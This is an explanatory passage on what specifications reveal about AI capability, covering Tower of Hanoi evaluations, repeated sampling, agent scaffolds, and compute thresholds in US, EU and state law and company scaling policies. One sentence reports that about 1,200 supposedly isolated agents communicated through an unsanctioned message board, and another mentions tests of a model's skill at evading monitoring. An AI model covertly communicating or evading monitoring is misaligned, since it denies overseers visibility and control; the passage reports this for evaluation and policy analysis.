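Developers also limit how much a model can write in one answer. A well-known dispute about this limit concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of N disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of

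2^N − 1

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models could solve small versions of this and other puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. They asked each model to list every move, with a budget of 64,000 tokens, and concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in their reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the answers for large N would not fit. At about 10 tokens per move, the list fits only if

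10 × (2^N − 1) ≤ 64,000

With 12 disks the list takes 40,950 tokens, and with 13 it takes 81,910, so 12 is the most a model could solve in this format. The true maximum could be lower, because the models' reasoning used the same budget. The limit of 12 is an upper bound for any model that has to list all the moves in one answer, however well it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the versions with more than 12 disks.

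But the models had begun to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Listing the 255 moves for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit, and one model did write that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues gave a better argument. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

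Two later experiments also suggest that the output limit was not the main problem at 8 disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still struggled with about 8 or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens and never ran out.

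A small error rate can account for much of the sudden drop. If a model makes a mistake on 0.27% of moves, it will complete 7 disks 71% of the time, 8 disks 50%, 9 disks 25% and 10 disks 6%. This calculation is only part of the explanation, because it treats every move as equally hard. The mistakes also need not come from randomness in how models pick tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, the model failed slightly earlier.

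The result changes if the model can write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing every move would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models answered in under 5,000, with very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program stays the same length however many disks there are, since it only states the three-part method.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are common in training data, so writing one shows little about how a model reasons. That is a good reason to forbid tools in a study of reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan object in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025) that a text-only test measures the effect of the restriction as well as the model's ability. An outsider who wants to know what a system with a code interpreter can do doesn't need to know whether the model invented or remembered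 the program.

A system can list the moves itself if it divides the work into many calls. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and returned one move. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

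If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its wrong votes all go to a single alternative, the chance of completing s moves with a required lead of m votes is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)^(−s)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero. The actual run finished without an error. The formula assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, but this was not quite true, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment shows only that a small model can carry out a very long procedure it is given.

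### Repeated attempts

Running the same model several times on the same problem also raises the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 1,000. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of seeing no success, and might conclude that the model could not do the task. At 20 tokens a second and 5,000 tokens per attempt, even the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can make about 345 attempts a day, which gives an 82% chance of at least one success.

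The formula uses the success rate on a particular problem, so an average over a benchmark can be misleading. Suppose a model solves 10% of a benchmark in one attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 independent attempts at each will solve about 99.5% of them. If it always solves one problem in ten and can never solve the rest, 50 attempts at each will still solve only 10%. Attempts may also share a mistaken idea, so 50 of them can be much less likely to succeed than 50 independent ones.

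Someone also has to recognise the right answer. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) distinguish lengthening one line of reasoning from sampling several separate answers, and note that sampling requires a way to select the best answer. Suppose p is 0.5% and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About two-thirds of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Taking the most common answer needs no checker, but works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

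Some tasks have results that can be checked reliably. A computer can check a formal proof, a programmer can run tests, and someone trying to break into a computer can see whether they got in. Repeated attempts are most useful for tasks like these, which include some dangerous ones. They don't help when there is only one chance to succeed, as when a car has to cross a junction safely.

Letting one attempt run longer may not be a good substitute for starting again. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Harder tasks probably account for some of this, but a long run can also mean that the model is stuck.

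### 10,000 agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

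If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. At a total cost of $5 million, for example, each agent would have cost less than $6 an hour. A description of the model would not include the number of agents, their running time or their cost, even if it gave the exact parameter count, training compute and context window. The same description would be just as accurate if one agent had worked for an hour.

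The result doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI has not published what a single agent could do with the same total budget. A dispute over credit also makes it harder to tell how much of the method the agents found by themselves. But the result does set a lower bound on what that model can do with that budget and scaffold. Someone who could run only one agent could not assume the same result.

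A budget can set an upper limit for a particular user. Someone with $100 cannot pay for a run that costs millions at today's prices. But the limit is specific to that user, and it weakens as prices fall or the system finds a cheaper way to do the task.

### Controlling a robot through text

A list of inputs and outputs can also make a system's reach look narrower than it is. A model that only produces text can operate anything that accepts written commands, such as a web browser or a laboratory instrument. Even if a developer describes a product only as a language model that reads and writes text, a customer could connect it to a program that reports a humanoid robot's position in words and turns the model's written commands into movements.

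In that case, an outsider could not rule out robot control just because the developer called the product a language model, though the model might do it badly. Success in a simulation would be weaker evidence about real robots, because they have worn joints and imperfect sensors and operate on floors that differ from the simulated ones. If the model succeeded in 60 of 100 simulated attempts, its true success rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and even 70% would be far too low for work near people.

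An outsider would need to know what receives the model's output, including any person who might follow its instructions, to rule out a physical action. A stated tool list does not prove that a system is isolated. METR's August 2026 report on an OpenAI evaluation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

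## How have laws and company safety rules used specifications in place of tests?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use specifications to decide which developers must test their models or publish information about them. A regulator cannot examine every model, and it needs to know whom the rules cover before any test results exist. Since 2023 lawmakers have usually set the threshold by the number of operations used to train a model, but their laws differ in how they treat models below it.

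### The thresholds in American and European law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

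The order's biological limit depended on both training compute and training data. It was lower than the general limit because a model trained only on DNA or proteins needs much less compute than a general model to become good at designing them. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the limit. But the limit applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. If a tenth of a language model's training tokens were biological sequences and the whole run took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have used 5 × 10²⁴ operations on biology, 50 times the limit, without falling under the order.

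The European Union set its general threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (text as of July 27, 2026), a model belongs in this class if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than the threshold. The European Commission can also decide to put a model in the class, whatever its compute.

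For such decisions, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first ones are mostly specifications: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. Later ones cover benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use, and its reach. The law presumes high reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach is not a capability, but it matters because even a mediocre model can do a lot of damage if thousands of companies depend on it.

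A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model is an exception. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require that argument to be based on the model's capabilities. So in Europe a specification creates the presumption, and the provider can overturn it only with evidence of what the model can do.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has no such procedure. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The National Law Review explains that the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but an analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law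 sets no particular standard for it.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. It originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced those thresholds with SB 53's definition and revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

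| Rule | Training operations | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can add models below the line; providers can contest | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

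### What happens below the line

The EU presumes that a model trained with a large amount of compute is highly capable. This is often wrong, as Falcon-180B's low scores showed, but the consequences of an error are modest. A provider with a weak model does some unnecessary work or wins an exception, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model trained with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

California's threshold works differently because the state has no power to add models that fall below it. SB 53 places no duties on a model below 10²⁶, whatever a test might show. In effect, this clears those models, although the legislature did not claim that they were safe. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law.

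Newsom had made the same point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10²⁶ figure. SB 53 imposes fewer demands on developers, so the burden is smaller if it covers the wrong ones, but it does no more about dangerous small models than SB 1047 would have done.

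### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination. Their reasons are much like Epoch AI's: compute is known before training, is easy to compare and can be audited. It also roughly tracks how much money a developer has. They do not think compute alone should determine which precautions a developer must take.

California's law sets similar criteria for its definitions, which the state's Department of Technology reviews every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must weigh: developers should be able to tell early whether they are covered, the test should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since public estimates of Anthropic's training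 compute were typically too high. An auditor inside the company could check the figure, but an ordinary outsider can't.

A threshold also exempts most developers from the law. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, so a university laboratory can tell whether it is covered without legal advice. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) supports thresholds because they help keep a policy narrow and proportionate, but warns that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

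### The objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds as governments had written them were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small models often outperform much larger ones. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with each year's models and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

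Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's premises, and their disagreement with Hooker is partly about what the threshold is for. A threshold that only selects which developers to examine first can still be useful if it misses some capable small models, as long as the regulator has another way to reach those models. The EU has another way and California does not, so Hooker's objection is stronger against California's law.

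In 2025 Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos described several ways for a developer to keep a model's abilities while reducing the compute that counts under the law. One is to reuse an existing model, for example by distilling it into a smaller one. Another is to train the model with less compute and let it use more when it answers.

According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The 8-billion-parameter example used 7.2 × 10²³, which would have cost about $1 million, so the clause would not have covered it even if it had been distilled from a frontier model. The clause would still have covered larger distilled models. The amended definition follows California's, which has no clause on distillation.

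The compute used to run a model is harder to deal with, because the user chooses it after the developer has finished training. A threshold on training compute can't account for the gains that AISI measured when it raised models' token budgets. A regulator can use the threshold to decide who must run tests, and then require those tests to use large budgets. This works well for models above the threshold, but it doesn't cover a model below it that becomes dangerous when someone spends a million dollars running it.

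Lawmakers could also set thresholds for companies instead of models. The revenue conditions in California and New York do this in part, but they apply only after a model has crossed 10²⁶ training operations. A law could instead cover every model from a company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. A company could not escape such a law by splitting its work into many small training runs, but the law would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

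### How many models will cross each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would pass 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). A regulator can supervise a few dozen models closely but would struggle with 300.

The forecast depends on public estimates of past training runs. If those estimates were generally as far off as they were for Anthropic, the forecast's counts are too high, particularly for 10²⁶.

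Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth. That is much easier to administer, but a developer can't know whether it is covered without knowing the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. The threshold also rises with the largest run, whether or not the danger has increased. Once somebody completes a run of 3 × 10²⁶, a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ is exempt, even if the same model would have been covered a month before.

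The EU's compute threshold is an initial figure that the Commission is expected to adjust and supplement with benchmarks, according to the explanatory recital as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise. But as training becomes more efficient, a given danger requires less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, so no single figure can serve both aims for long.

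### If frontier models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Whether the state laws cover those models depends on what counts as training.

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, so the two counts roughly match. Most of those Claude models therefore probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. New York's new definition starts from the same threshold as California's and also includes the original run, according to IRMI.

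The EU's recital also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which California's list does not mention. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training text with another model. The items on California's list total 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold of 10²⁶. Adding the synthetic text brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Under California's law, the count "shall include" the listed items, so a court might decide that others count as well.

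A single model above the 10²⁶ threshold makes a company a frontier developer under California's SB 53. Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models may have been above it. If so, Anthropic has to publish a framework, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, even one that advances the frontier. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

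The gap is likely to grow. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer training methods need only a third as many to produce the same abilities. A new model could then match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ operations. After any further improvement in methods, a company could match it while staying below the threshold.

This doesn't show that anyone is hiding a dangerous model. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models regardless and wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. The simplest fix seems to be lowering the threshold while keeping the $500 million revenue condition, which would cover the largest companies' main models without burdening small companies much. The new threshold would also become outdated eventually.

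California may rely less on compute. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency, after consulting outside experts, recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the legislature would have to decide how standards for "all" companies apply to very small ones.

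### When companies had to test again

AI companies have instead used compute to decide when an old test result no longer applies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute increased fourfold during training, and every three months regardless.

The rule relied on a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to make its tests strict enough that, if a model with effective compute E passed, a model would need at least 6E to become dangerous. If the tests were that strict, any model up to 4E was safe without a new test, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. The rule in effect used a specification to extend the upper bound set by one model's test to its successors.

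OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 12- to 30-fold a year, a twofold trigger requires new tests about every two to three months, a fourfold trigger every five to seven months, and a sixfold trigger every six to nine months.

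Post-training was the weak point, because a single good enhancement could improve a model as much as the whole margin of extra compute would. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also required tests after a set period of fine-tuning progress, even if compute had not changed.

People argued publicly over this trigger when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The model beat Claude 3 Opus, its larger predecessor from three months earlier, on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published, and it cost a fifth as much to use. It was hard to see how such a clear improvement could fall below the fourfold threshold. Anthropic ran its tests for dangerous abilities anyway, and the British government's institute tested the model before release. But outsiders could not tell whether the policy had required the tests, because Anthropic published neither the model's compute nor how it converted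 that figure into effective compute.

Capability clearly rose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, but pretraining loss did not change, according to figures Anthropic published in December 2026. If Anthropic had calculated effective compute from pretraining loss alone, it would have found no increase, and such a trigger would not have led to a new test.

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger, and other companies have moved towards judging the finished model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers each new frontier model it releases, as well as updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a new assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. These rules would have covered 3.7 Sonnet. They are also vaguer, because the company has to decide what is meaningful. It also needs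 some test results before it can decide whether to run the full tests.

Kaplan's proposal for pacing the whole industry goes further in the same direction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the proposal combines tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. It would also give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal processes.

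### Lighter testing for smaller models

Companies often test a smaller or cheaper model less thoroughly than their best one, reasoning that if the best model passed, the weaker one would too. This prediction is sound when both models had the same training data and methods and differ only in size, since general ability rises fairly steadily with compute within a model family.

Specifications are a poor substitute for tests when post-training differs. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had grounds for this claim because it had stronger reasoning models. But GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most users at the time. A model that is not at the frontier can still be more capable than the one most people use,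 as GPT-4.1 was at programming.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of the largest models, from July 2025, takes a more careful approach. A provider can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The provider must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which can be quick ones, and that no known difference in architecture, tools or safeguards would be expected to increase the risk. The specifications support a small number of tests instead of replacing them. But a quick benchmark may not measure the ability that matters.

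### Safety cases that argue from inability

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments developers might make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The simplest, inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or someone wanted it to. The others are that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted, and that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

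Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks later that year. The developer first lists the ways the model might help an attacker, such as finding an unknown flaw in a company's software. For each, it chooses test tasks that should be no harder than the real task. It then shows that the model fails them, even with good tools and competent testers. If every step is sound, the model can't help an attacker in those ways.

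The main evidence for this argument is that the model failed at something, so the argument has all the problems of failed tests. An attacker might also do the hard step themselves and leave the rest to the model. Specifications help state which system the argument covers, including its tools and running budget. They can also support a margin for future improvements, as in Anthropic's old policy.

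In practice, Anthropic's risk reports also rely on tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI speeding up AI research. It found that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs that the work was accelerating. Published specifications could not have replaced that evidence, because whether a model speeds up a laboratory's work depends on how the staff use it.

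Arguments from specifications alone exist for systems that raise little concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy put systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk in its lowest class and gave as examples a 2018 language model and a program that only plays chess, without test results for either.

The chess program is a stronger example than the 2018 language model. It receives board positions and returns moves, so as long as something plays those moves on a board, it can't write malware or explain how to grow a virus. The language model produces text, and the argument for its safety is that no model of that age and size has ever done anything dangerous. That argument is convincing for the model as it was in 2018, but a copy of the same size trained today on text from a much stronger model would need a new argument.
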